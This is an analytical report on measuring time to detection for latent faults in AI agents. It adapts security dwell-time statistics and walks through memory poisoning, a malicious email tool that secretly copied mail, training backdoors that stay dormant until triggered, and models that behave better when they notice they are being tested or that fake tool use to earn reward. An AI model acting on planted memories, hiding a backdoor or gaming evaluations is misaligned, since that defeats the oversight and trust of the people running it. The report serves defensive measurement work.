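# Measuring time to detection for latent misbehavior in deployed AI agents

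## Dwell time, AI agents and misbehavior that stays hidden

In computer security, dwell time is the time between the start of a compromise and its detection. The same interval exists for AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can have a fault for weeks before its owner finds out, and the damage in that time depends a good deal on what the agent has permission to access.

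An ordinary network intrusion often begins when an attacker exploits a flaw in an internet-facing program or phones an employee and persuades them to reveal a password. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly summary of the security firm's own investigations, attributes 32% of intrusions in 2025 to exploits and 11% to such phone calls. The attacker then looks around, collects more passwords and moves to other machines. Sometimes one group breaks in and a partner group does the rest, and the median time to that hand-off was 22 seconds. Extortionists then encrypt the victim's files and demand money, which makes the intrusion obvious. Spies prefer to stay undetected and keep reading the victim's data. They log in with real passwords, use the administrative tools already on the machines and settle on devices that keep few records, so most of what they do looks like normal work.

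The definition of dwell time is a subtraction:

dwell time = time of detection − time of onset

Google Cloud, Mandiant's parent, describes dwell time as "the period an attacker is on a system from compromise to detection". Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days. The onset of a network intrusion is normally the attacker's first access, and detection is the moment a responsible person recognizes what is going on. The defender witnesses only the detection. As TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* points out, seeing clear evidence of trouble is different from knowing when it began, and investigators have to work backwards through logs to find out.

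### Neighboring measures

Several other measures sound similar to dwell time but measure different things. A hypothetical intrusion helps distinguish them. At 9:00 on March 2, an attacker logs in to an employee's laptop with a stolen password. Half an hour later, the attacker opens a session on a file server. At 9:00 on March 4, monitoring software raises an alert about an odd download, and the alert joins a queue. An analyst reviews it on the morning of March 11 and recognizes by 9:00 that there is an intruder. At 9:00 on March 12, the IT staff disable the account and cut off both machines.

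| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First access | First spread to another machine | 30 minutes |
| Time to detect, if the alert counts as detection | First access | Alert | 2 days |
| Dwell time | First access | A person recognizes the intrusion | 9 days |
| Time to contain, counted from first access | First access | The attacker can do no further harm | 10 days |
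| Time to contain, counted from detection | Detection | The attacker can do no further harm | 1 day |

Mean time to detect is an average over many incidents. TechTarget defines it as the time an organization takes to realize that an incident requires a response, which would make it an average of dwell times. Many security teams instead measure only up to the alert. The vendor Prophet Security criticizes this practice in an article it contributed to The Hacker News, a computer security news site. Prophet argues that built-in detection rules push the figure close to zero for known attack techniques, even though an analyst still has to get to the alert and then spend another 20 to 40 minutes investigating it properly. Its estimate that only 5 to 15% of alerts get a full investigation deserves some suspicion, because Prophet sells software that does the investigating, but its point about the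 definition holds regardless. In the invented case, the two conventions differ by a week.

Breakout time measures the attacker's speed and does not depend on detection. CrowdStrike (2026), another security firm, defines it as the time between initial access and the first movement onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it found an average of 29 minutes and a minimum of 27 seconds. Those figures help explain why defenders care about dwell time, since an intruder who goes unnoticed for days has usually had time to get well beyond the first machine.

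Containment is the moment when no further harm is possible, but published sources measure the time to reach it differently. TechTarget's time to contain includes the time to detect. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on IBM's annual survey of breached organizations, gives 183 days to identify a breach and a further 64 to contain it. Under TechTarget's definition, the time to contain would be all 247 days. IBM also uses "identify" to mean finding the breach, while TechTarget uses it for the diagnosis that follows.

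### AI agents and their parts

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't fit this description. An agent in a purchasing department might read a supplier's email, look up the contract, decide that the invoice is in order and approve the payment without anyone intervening. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, also includes outside data sources, memory and planning workflows among an agent system's parts. It notes that agents prove their identity to other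 services with secret keys or tokens.

A hidden fault can sit in any of these parts. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, shape everything the model does. Someone who slips bad examples into the training data can create a backdoor in the weights, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input. The agent's instructions are easier to reach. They include the text that the developer and the user write and, in practice, any text the agent reads during a task. A web page or an email can contain sentences addressed to the model, and the model may follow them as if its owner had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

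An injected instruction might affect only the task at hand, but it can last if the assistant saves it to memory. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button's link opens the assistant with a pre-filled prompt that includes an instruction to remember a certain cloud provider as the best choice for companies. Weeks later, when nobody remembers the click, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare providers, gets a detailed analysis in favor of that one, and signs a contract worth millions.

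The finance chief is a fictional example, but the buttons are real. Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this type, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links from email traffic. The companies were all real businesses seeking publicity, not criminal gangs. The researchers say the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, so the 50 prompts are attempts, and it is unknown how many changed an assistant's later recommendations.

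An agent's tools are usually other people's programs, and its owner may never have read their code. Credentials make every other fault worse. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all that access, including the power to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs appear to show legitimate, routine work, which delays detection.

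### Planted compromise and latent misalignment

A planted compromise is a hidden change that an outsider has made to an agent's memory, its tools or the model itself. One well-documented case is postmark-mcp, a program that let AI assistants send email. Its author had copied it from the official software of Postmark, an email delivery company. According to Koi, the security firm that caught it, the first fifteen versions worked properly. The sixteenth added one line, which sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. An assistant using the tool would have received no sign of this, because each email went out and the tool reported success.

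Koi warns of tools that behave well "for months" before turning malicious, but this one turned within two days. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on September 15, 2025, and the malicious version was released on September 17. The Hacker News also reports 1,643 downloads in total, whereas Koi reported 1,500 a week and guessed from that higher figure that some 300 organizations were affected. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from the public repository, but machines already running it kept forwarding mail. Koi therefore detected the compromise well before it could be considered contained.

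Latent misalignment is a tendency to act against the developer's or user's intent that arises in training, without an outside attacker, and shows only in some conditions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless instance. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No failed test or jump in a training metric pointed to a cause, and the habit grew over several model generations before OpenAI traced it to a reward signal that had accidentally favored such metaphors in the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other modes combined. A user who never switched Nerdy on could easily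 have taken the occasional goblin for chance.

A forum commenter, Jayjader, quotes OpenAI's description of "Calculator Hacking" in the same model, GPT-5.1. A bug in training rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI says this made up most of the model's deceptive behavior at deployment.

NIST's notice makes the same distinction, listing attacks and deliberately placed backdoors separately from the risk that an uncompromised model pursues misaligned objectives. For measurement, the important difference is when the problem starts. An intrusion starts on a specific date, though investigators may struggle to find it. With postmark-mcp, it is the day a given user installed version 1.0.16. A misaligned tendency may have been in the model since training, in which case the agent had it from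 its first day of work, as did every other agent built on the same model. Training also builds up such a tendency in small steps, so it may be impossible to say which day it began. Investigators also have no attacker's address to search for in the email logs, unlike in the Postmark case.

The two categories overlap in one case, when an outsider introduces a backdoor through the training data. The backdoor is a planted compromise by origin, but to the company that deploys the agent it resembles misalignment, because the agent already had the backdoor when it arrived.

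### Why a test before release does not supply the number

Developers cannot measure dwell time by testing a model before release, because dwell time depends on where the agent works as well as on the agent itself. If two companies run identical agents with the same fault, one may find it in a day because somebody reads the logs, while the other takes a year. Some faults also do not exist yet at the time of the test. For example, a careful reviewer would have correctly passed version 1.0.15 of the Postmark tool.

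Other faults appear only under a condition that the test lacks. Suppose a fault appears in one task out of 10,000, and the developer runs 1,000 test tasks that resemble real use. The chance that the fault never appears in the test is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. At a company whose agents handle 100,000 tasks a day, it would occur ten times a day on average. Real tests are often less likely to reveal a fault, because the fault may need a condition that no test task contains, such as a very long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company put into limited internal use. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs.

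Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to monitor models after release. OpenAI has reported that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations that judge a model by its behavior. A model that behaves better when observed will pass such an evaluation and be deployed with its faults undetected.

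Better tests help with part of this. The OpenAI passage that Jayjader quotes describes an evaluation built from real GPT-5 traffic, which revealed Calculator Hacking, a new form of misalignment in the successor model. Such tests can keep some faults from reaching users. For the faults that get through, they can perhaps estimate how often the misbehavior will occur, but that frequency alone doesn't determine the time to detection, which also depends on who is watching.

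To measure dwell time for agents, one has to decide when the clock starts, when it stops, what sets the delay, and how to count the cases that nobody found. In Microsoft's example of the finance chief, the clock could start when the instruction entered the assistant's memory, or weeks later with the first slanted recommendation. It could stop when a filter flagged the link, or only when an employee read the flag and understood it. The delay might come from the instruction, which had no effect until someone asked about cloud providers, or from a company that never checked what its assistants had stored. Other companies may have the same entry in memory and never find it, and an average over the known cases leaves them out.

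## How security firms compute dwell time and what their figures show

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. When it reached 10 days in 2023, Google Cloud called the drop "a big win for defenders". Anyone considering Mandiant's method for AI agents would benefit from knowing which cases it counts and how much of the decline is due to defenders.

### How Mandiant arrives at a number

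Mandiant's figures describe its own cases. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the firm identified between January 1 and December 31, 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of investigations. An intrusion that began in 2021 and came to light in 2025 therefore counts toward 2025. Some earlier reporting years aren't calendar years. In the 2021 edition, "2020" ran from October 2019 to September 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor*. The next edition covered the fifteen months from October 2020 to December 2021.

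Mandiant's data includes only intrusions that an organization learned of and then brought in Mandiant to handle. It omits intrusions that nobody has found and those that the victim's own staff cleaned up without help. By contrast, Sophos' *2023 Active Adversary Report for Business Leaders* (2023), which draws on that rival firm's own case files, points out that ransomware attacks will always be common in this kind of data because they are the most visible and destructive and often require the most expert help. SecurityWeek adds that Mandiant has less telemetry than the big vendors of monitoring software, and that its numbers "cannot be interpreted as global statistics".

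There are also fewer cases than half a million hours might suggest. Mandiant gives its distributions of dwell time in percentages, but it is possible to work back from them to whole numbers. The percentages for 2025 fit 412 cases, of which 54 involved ransomware. Those for 2024 fit 443 cases, of which 92 involved ransomware. (Exact multiples of these numbers could fit as well.)

Mandiant's investigators infer when an intrusion began from traces, such as a login with a stolen password. They rely on the earliest evidence that survives, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. For this reason, SecurityWeek refers to the "assumed initial intrusion".

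Lost evidence makes dwell times look shorter than they were. Mandiant describes attackers who clear logs and disguise when they changed files, and the standard practice is to keep logs for only 90 days. Suppose an attacker breaks in on January 1 and someone notices on December 1. The real dwell time is 334 days, but if the only traces are in logs that go back 90 days, investigators can't date the intrusion earlier than September 2, so they record the dwell time as 90 days or fewer.

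Dwell time ends when the organization learns of the compromise, regardless of the source. Mandiant distinguishes between internal detection, notification by an external entity such as the police or a security company, and notification by the adversary, usually through a ransom note. Its examples of internal detection include an alert from a security appliance, so dwell time may end with an alert that nobody has read yet.

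Mandiant reports the median, the middle value when cases are ordered by length. A median suits dwell times because a few of them are very long. If nine intrusions last 10 days each and one lasts 1,500, the median is 10 days and the mean is 159. The median describes the typical case fairly here, but it would still be 10 days if the long intrusion had lasted ten years, which matters to anyone worried mainly about the worst cases. In 2025, 6% of Mandiant's cases had lasted more than a year.

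### The figures from 2011 to 2025

The table shows the medians in days, followed by the share of cases that organizations noticed themselves. "Noticed externally" includes ransom notes. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) has the same figures for the years up to 2024.

| Year | All cases | Noticed internally | Noticed externally | Share noticed internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
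| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

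The median fell every year until 2023, except for a small rise in 2017, and has risen twice since then. Even the lowest median leaves an attacker plenty of time. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients' systems with permission, take five to seven days on average to reach their goals.

The latest rise in the median, from 11 days to 14, is small enough to be chance. Of the 412 cases in 2025, 171 ended within a week, and the median is about 35 cases later, at day 14, so about five cases ended per day in between. If the 412 cases were a random sample from a larger population of intrusions, the median's position among cases ordered by dwell time would be uncertain by about 20 places in either direction (roughly the square root of 412), or about four days. Mandiant, however, attributes the rise to more long-running espionage and more North Korean IT workers among its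 cases.

### Who noticed, and what kind of attack it was

In 2025, organizations detected 52% of the intrusions themselves, after a median of 9 days. External entities told them about another 34%, after a median of 26 days, and adversaries announced the remaining 14%, after a median of 7 days. In *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement that accompanied the report, Kutscher (2026) interprets the rise in internal detection from 43% to 52% as a sign that organizations are seeing more of what happens on their own systems. But the internal share was 62% in 2017 and 59% in 2018 and 2020, so the 2025 figure looks more like a partial recovery.

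The 2025 external median in the table is somewhat suspect. It rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25, although its two components hardly changed. The median for external entities was 26 days in both years, and the median for adversaries went from 5 to 7. Adversaries also made up a slightly larger share of the external cases in 2025, which should have lowered the combined median. Perhaps the 25 days cover external entities alone.

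The type of attack affects dwell time much more than who noticed it. In 2025, the median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. Several of these workers stayed for more than a year. In the cases up to 2024, Mandiant found that they had mainly done the work they were hired for, though they often gained enough access to modify code and run network systems. They are probably the closest parallel in Mandiant's cases to an AI agent with latent misalignment, because the organization itself gave them their accounts and most of what they do is ordinary work.

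The longest figure is for intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that espionage groups install on network appliances and similar devices that can't run the usual monitoring software. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days for these cases. Because this is an average, a few very long intrusions may have raised it, and it isn't directly comparable with the medians. It is also more than four times the usual log retention period of 90 days, so the logs of the break-in have often been deleted by the time anyone looks for them.

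### How ransomware lowers the median

In 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 10% of other cases. The ransomware cases disclosed by the attacker had a median dwell time of five days. Mandiant explains that extortionists benefit from turning an intrusion into money quickly. Unless the defender finds the intruder first, the attacker determines the dwell time in such cases, so it falls if ransomware crews work faster.

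This seems to have happened in 2023, when the overall median dropped from 16 days to 10. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024), a blogger's commentary, attributes the improvement to the fact that "the attacker helped a bit more". It quotes Mandiant's explanation that ransomware had grown from 18% to 23% of cases and its median had fallen from 9 days to 5.

A change in the mix of attacks can lower the median dwell time even if each kind of attack lasts as long as before. For example, a firm might see 100 cases a year, each lasting either 5 days or 60. If 40 are short and 60 are long in the first year, the median is 60 days. If 60 are short and 40 are long in the second year, the median falls to 5 days, while the mean falls only from 38 days to 27. The median can also stay the same when the mix changes. If short cases had risen from 10% to 40% of the total, it would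 have stayed at 60 days.

Real dwell times take more than two values, so the effect is smaller. Mandiant's figures for 2020 allow a rough estimate of it. The median fell that year from 56 days to 24, while ransomware grew from 14% of cases to 25%. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant called the surge in ransomware a "major factor" and also gave some credit to better detection. The median was 5 days for ransomware cases and 45 for all others, so without ransomware the 2020 figure would have been 45 days instead of 24. Ransomware therefore accounts for at most 21 of the 32 days by which the median fell, or about two-thirds. Its share may be smaller because ransomware cases had presumably lowered the 2019 median a little already. The remaining 11 days or more came from shorter dwell times in other cases.

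The regional figures for 2020 fit this. In the Americas, where over 27% of cases involved ransomware, the median dropped from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware declined, the median rose from 54 days to 76. It also rose in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, from 54 days to 66. The worldwide median more than halved even though the medians for two of the three regions rose.

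However, ransomware can't explain the whole series. If it had been the main cause, the median should have risen again when ransomware became less common. Between 2020 and 2022, ransomware's share of cases fell from 25% to 18% and Mandiant (2023) reported that state espionage was rising, yet the median fell from 24 days to 16. The median for cases without ransomware also fell, from 45 days in 2020 to between 14 and 30 days in 2025, when ransomware's share was 13%. The 2025 figure must have been at least 14 days, the median for all cases, because leaving out the mostly shorter ransomware cases cannot lower the median. It must have been at most 30 days because 59% of the cases without ransomware ended within that time.

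Ransomware doesn't fully explain the fall in dwell time before 2020 either. Only 14% of the 2019 cases involved ransomware. Even if those were the shortest cases, the median of the remaining cases would be at the 57th percentile of all cases. Since 70% of all cases that year ended within six months, the median without ransomware was also under six months, whereas the overall median had been 416 days in 2011 and 205 in 2014. Intrusions lasting more than six months also became less common, falling from 32% of all cases in 2018 to 13% of cases without ransomware in 2025.

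The same arithmetic applies to the recent rise. Between 2024 and 2025, ransomware's share of cases fell from 21% to 13%, and the proportion of all cases that ended within a week fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. If ransomware's share had stayed at 21%, the 2025 proportion would have been about 42.1%, so the decline of ransomware explains roughly a sixth of the change. Nearly half came from ransomware cases, of which 48.1% ended within a week in 2025, compared with 56.5% the year before. The remaining third or slightly more came from other kinds of intrusion, where additional espionage cases could have lowered the proportion that ended within a week.

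It is hard to credit defenders with the part of the fall in dwell time that ransomware doesn't explain, because the mix of cases has surely changed in other ways too, and ransomware is the only part that readers can remove using Mandiant's figures. In 2011, 94% of the organizations in Mandiant's files had learned of the intrusion from someone else. Companies that call an investigator because the police contacted them may have quite different intruders from companies that call because their own software raised an alarm.

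The best evidence that defenders have become faster is probably the median dwell time for cases detected internally, which fell from 50.5 days in 2018 to 9 in 2025. By definition, these cases exclude intrusions discovered through a ransom note, and only about a tenth of them involved ransomware in 2025. This is also the more relevant figure for AI agents, because latent misbehavior doesn't normally come with anything like a ransom note.

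### Other firms' figures

Different firms' case files can show different trends for the same year. Sophos' *Attacker Dwell Time Increased by 36 Percent* (2022) reports a rise for 2021, when Mandiant's median fell from 24 days to 21. Sophos found the same gap between types of attack, with a median of 11 days for ransomware victims and 34 days for organizations where the intruder had not yet carried out a major attack. Dwell times were also longer in education and in organizations with fewer than 500 employees. A firm with many small clients should therefore expect a higher median than one that works mostly for large companies, even if both sets of clients detect intruders equally well for their size.

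IBM's mean time to identify a breach is more than ten times Mandiant's median. *The Metric to Anchor Your Agentic SOC Evaluation On*, a blog post from the security monitoring provider Binary Defense, gives IBM's mean as about 181 days in the 2025 edition and 194 in the previous one. SecureWorld gives 183 days for the 2026 edition.

Part of the gap between 14 and 181 days comes from comparing a median with a mean. Mandiant's distribution for 2025 gives a rough range for the mean of its cases. If every case had the shortest dwell time in its band (zero for those under a week, 8 days for those between 8 and 30, and so on), the mean would be about 45 days, three times the median. If every case were in the middle of its band, the mean would be around 116 days. The true value is probably between the two, since shorter cases tend to be more common within a band. On that estimate, the choice of average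 accounts for roughly a fifth to three-fifths of the gap.

The rest of the difference between the two firms' figures has to come from the data. IBM relies on what breached organizations report about themselves, while Mandiant's investigators examine the affected systems. Both methods can produce errors, since a manager may misremember when an intrusion began and an investigator may find that the logs don't go back that far. The firms also count different events. IBM studies data breaches, but Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 investigations. An intrusion stopped before any data is stolen can appear in Mandiant's figures as a short case but would not appear in IBM's. As Binary Defense says, the two figures don't measure the same thing, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show who is doing better.

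All of these firms sell detection or investigation services. It is unclear which way this would bias their figures, since long dwell times give customers a reason to buy monitoring and falling ones suggest that monitoring works. The firms' commercial interest is clearer in their recommendations. Binary Defense advises buyers of AI-based monitoring to ask each vendor for its customers' median dwell time before and after they installed the product, though it acknowledges that crediting a change to a single tool is difficult. Changes in the mix of attacks add to the difficulty, because a customer targeted by spies one year and a ransomware crew the next would show a much shorter dwell time regardless of the product.

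## When the clock starts for an AI agent

Mandiant starts the clock at an intruder's first access, or at the earliest surviving trace of it. For a fault in an AI agent, the clock could start at any of at least five events: the fault comes into existence, it enters a deployed agent, its trigger first occurs, the agent first acts on the fault, or harm first results.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of instructions planted in agents' memories, gives an example that helps distinguish these events. An assistant reads an imported note that says expense summaries should name Harbor Clearing as the recipient of reimbursements, and saves this as a standing rule. Someone later removes the note. When an employee asks for a routine summary in a new session, the assistant names Harbor Clearing, although the expense record names Northstar Travel.

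Suppose the attacker wrote the note three days before the assistant read it on day 0. On day 33, an employee first asks for a summary, and the assistant happens to copy the right recipient from the record. On day 40, it names Harbor Clearing instead. The money goes out on day 42, and a bookkeeper notices on day 47.

| Event | Day | Days until detection | What the interval measures | Who could observe the event |
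|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation: the attacker writes the note | −3 | 50 | How long the fault has existed anywhere | The attacker |
| Entry: the assistant saves the rule | 0 | 47 | How long the owner could have found the fault by looking | The owner, if the software logs changes to memory |
| First trigger: someone asks for a summary | 33 | 14 | How long the agent has had occasion to do harm | Anyone who knows the trigger, which may be nobody until later |
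| First act: the assistant names the wrong recipient | 40 | 7 | How long harmful behavior went unnoticed | Anyone who compares the summary with the expense record |
| First harm: the money goes out | 42 | 5 | How long the damage went unnoticed | Northstar Travel, which is still waiting for its money |

The dormant interval in this case, from the planting of the entry to the agent's first harmful action, is 40 days. The active interval, from that action to detection, is 7 days. The case therefore lasted 7 days if the clock starts at the first harmful action, or 47 days, the full dwell time, if it starts when the entry was planted. Planting the entry is the closest equivalent of an intruder's first access, because the agent's owner has nothing to find before then.

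### How the five events come apart

Researchers who plant a fault know most of these dates. Their experiments show that any of the events can happen without the next.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all current in spring 2026, with documents designed to make them save a false memory about the user. When the model managed its own memory and the false memory concerned actions the agent should take, attempts succeeded between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of the time. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker's only confirmation of success is the arrival of stolen data. So even the attacker may not know the date of entry, only the date of creation.

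Users rarely see the entry happen either. Microsoft (2026) notes that changes to an agent's memory usually take place separately from its exchanges with the user. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a 2025 demonstration by Unit 42 researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used a travel assistant that read a web page about national parks with a hidden instruction in it. The assistant answered the user's question normally, and the instruction entered its memory through the summary the software wrote at the end of the session.

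An owner can date the entry afterwards only if the memory software keeps suitable records. Microsoft guidance recommends an audit trail that includes each memory's source. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security firm Forcepoint has a similar proposal that would also record whether a user confirmed the memory. Some assistants let users read what they have saved, but Das and colleagues note that users may have no way to inspect memories that index text for later searches.

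A saved entry has no effect until the software retrieves it and passes it to the model. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes what survives in storage from what can influence a particular run. Even a retrieved entry may have no effect. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted entries through five memory systems. In the basic version of the test, when an entry was available for a task, the agent acted on it about 23% of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with the fifth. A trigger can easily pass without incident, as on day 33 in the example.

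The first act is hard to notice when the agent does the rest of its work properly. Wang and colleagues looked at cases in which the agent had retained the planted rule. In 55.71% of these cases, averaged over four agent setups, the agent followed the rule and finished the task without any anomaly, such as going in circles or contradicting itself. The task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which made retention easier than it might otherwise have been, but the figure covers only what happened after the rule was retained. The test also doesn't measure harm, because it checks which recipient the agent names and not whether anybody pays.

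### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Creation | Entry | First trigger | Easiest date to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory entry | Someone writes the misleading text | The agent saves it | A request on a related subject | Entry, if the software dates its memories |
| Malicious tool or add-on | A developer publishes the harmful version | The owner installs it or updates to it | Often the first use | Creation, from the public release history |
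| Backdoor trained into the model | Training combines poisoned data with the rest | The owner puts the model to work | An input that the attacker chose | Entry, from deployment records |
| Misalignment that arose in training | Training strengthens the tendency step by step | The owner puts the model to work | Conditions that nobody chose and perhaps nobody knows | Entry, from deployment records |

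The malicious version of postmark-mcp copied every email to its developer, so the trigger and the first act happened at the same time. For each user, the dormant interval lasted only from the update to the next email they sent. A user who updated a week late had a dwell time a week shorter than one who updated immediately.

Harmful behavior built into a tool could also stay dormant for a long time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a scenario in which a popular add-on contains a destructive rule. Agents that use the add-on work normally for months, until a routine-looking email meets the rule's conditions and many copies of an agent destroy data at once. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the complete sequence up to August 5, 2026, but researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

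### How long planted memories last

Experiments on planted memories usually measure survival in sessions, tasks or rounds of conversation rather than days. Das and colleagues built an email assistant, had it read one malicious email and then ran up to 100 harmless sessions before the user brought up a sensitive subject such as tax. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the planted entry still led to stolen data in 80% to 100% of tests after 100 sessions, depending on the type of memory. The success rate did not decline steadily between 0 and 100 sessions, but it varied widely when the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions, which suggests that the other contents of the memory mattered more than the entry's age. The experiment stopped at 100 sessions, so it does not show how long an entry can survive.

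MemoryDojo, which ran sequences of up to 60 tasks, did find a decline. The share of tasks in which the agent acted on the entry fell over time in four of the five memory systems. It stayed at about 15% in the fifth, Letta, which keeps a core set of memories permanently available to the model. Yang and colleagues then repeated the test with memories that already held around 50 earlier conversations. The share dropped to between 0% and 5.3%, with Letta at 0% and Memora at 5.3%, but 45% of Memora's sequences still contained at least one harmful act. In Memora at least, a fuller memory made harmful acts rarer without removing the fault, and rarer acts would tend to lengthen the dormant interval.

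Other results suggest that entries can survive in a busy memory. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, report corruption rates of 39% to 44% with 500 records in memory. An unrelated paper, also called *MemPoison* (2026), describes entries that kept working through 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, even when the software merged, updated or discarded memories.

Some agents' memories limit how long the dormant interval can last. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory that keeps only the most recent text. Ordinary planted entries disappeared once the memory filled up, but entries that caused the agent to save them again lasted through all of the 20 or so rounds. Unit 42 reports that developers using Amazon's Bedrock service can set agents to keep memories for up to 365 days. That would cap the dormant interval at a year, unless the agent copies the entry into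 a newer one.

Agents sometimes copy planted material. In MemoryDojo's tests with stronger attacks, agents retrieved at least one later copy or altered version of the original entry in 37% to 63% of the tasks where they retrieved planted material. An investigator who finds only a copy will date the planting too late.

The length of the dormant interval depends heavily on what users ask about. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, requests related to a planted memory retrieved it 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated requests. A planted memory about tax returns might have no effect from May until the following spring, while one about meeting invitations could take effect the same afternoon. The same number of sessions can also span very different lengths of time. One person might take three months to reach 100 sessions, while a busy customer service agent might take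 an hour.

### Faults that come from training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on dormant backdoors in language models, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka recounts that the behavior survived standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training, which tries to provoke the bad behavior in order to remove it, sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger better and hide the behavior. If a company had deployed such a model on July 1, 2023, with the current date in its instructions, every copy would have received the trigger on January 1, 2024, so the dormant interval would have been at least 184 days.

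Hubinger and colleagues knew when their backdoor was created because they inserted it themselves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that a backdoor's creation can be harder to date. They told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the comparison prompts.

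The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the same task with the same name. Training then tends to associate German with the task, which is the more prominent feature, so the effect doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the feature that predicts it. In a simplified statistical model, the strength of the backdoor is

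L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of their tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to associate the trait with the task (a) and with the name (c). With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and identical tasks (q = 1), 5,000 poisoned examples produce a strength of 3% without clean data. The strength rises to 37% with 1,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000, and no single clean example creates the backdoor.

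The effect also occurred with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the cheating examples alone, compared with 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were clean. Under a normal prompt, the share stayed close to the untrained model's.

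An attacker could therefore finish preparing the data in January, and the backdoor could form in June, when a developer mixes in ordinary examples. An inspector who trained a test model on the poisoned file in March would correctly report that no backdoor had formed. The language experiments fine-tuned two small models, so it is uncertain how often this would happen when training a large model. A reasonable start date is the end of the training run that produced the deployed model, since the fault is then in its final form.

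Something similar could happen without an attacker. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialized models, an unintended trait of one specialized model might appear in the new model only in that specialized model's subject area. This would be latent misalignment with a trigger that nobody chose. A developer who has kept intermediate versions of the model can test them to narrow down when a tendency appeared, but only after learning what to look for. The company that runs the agent usually can't do this, but it knows when it started using the model, so its only practical option is to measure the dormant interval from entry.

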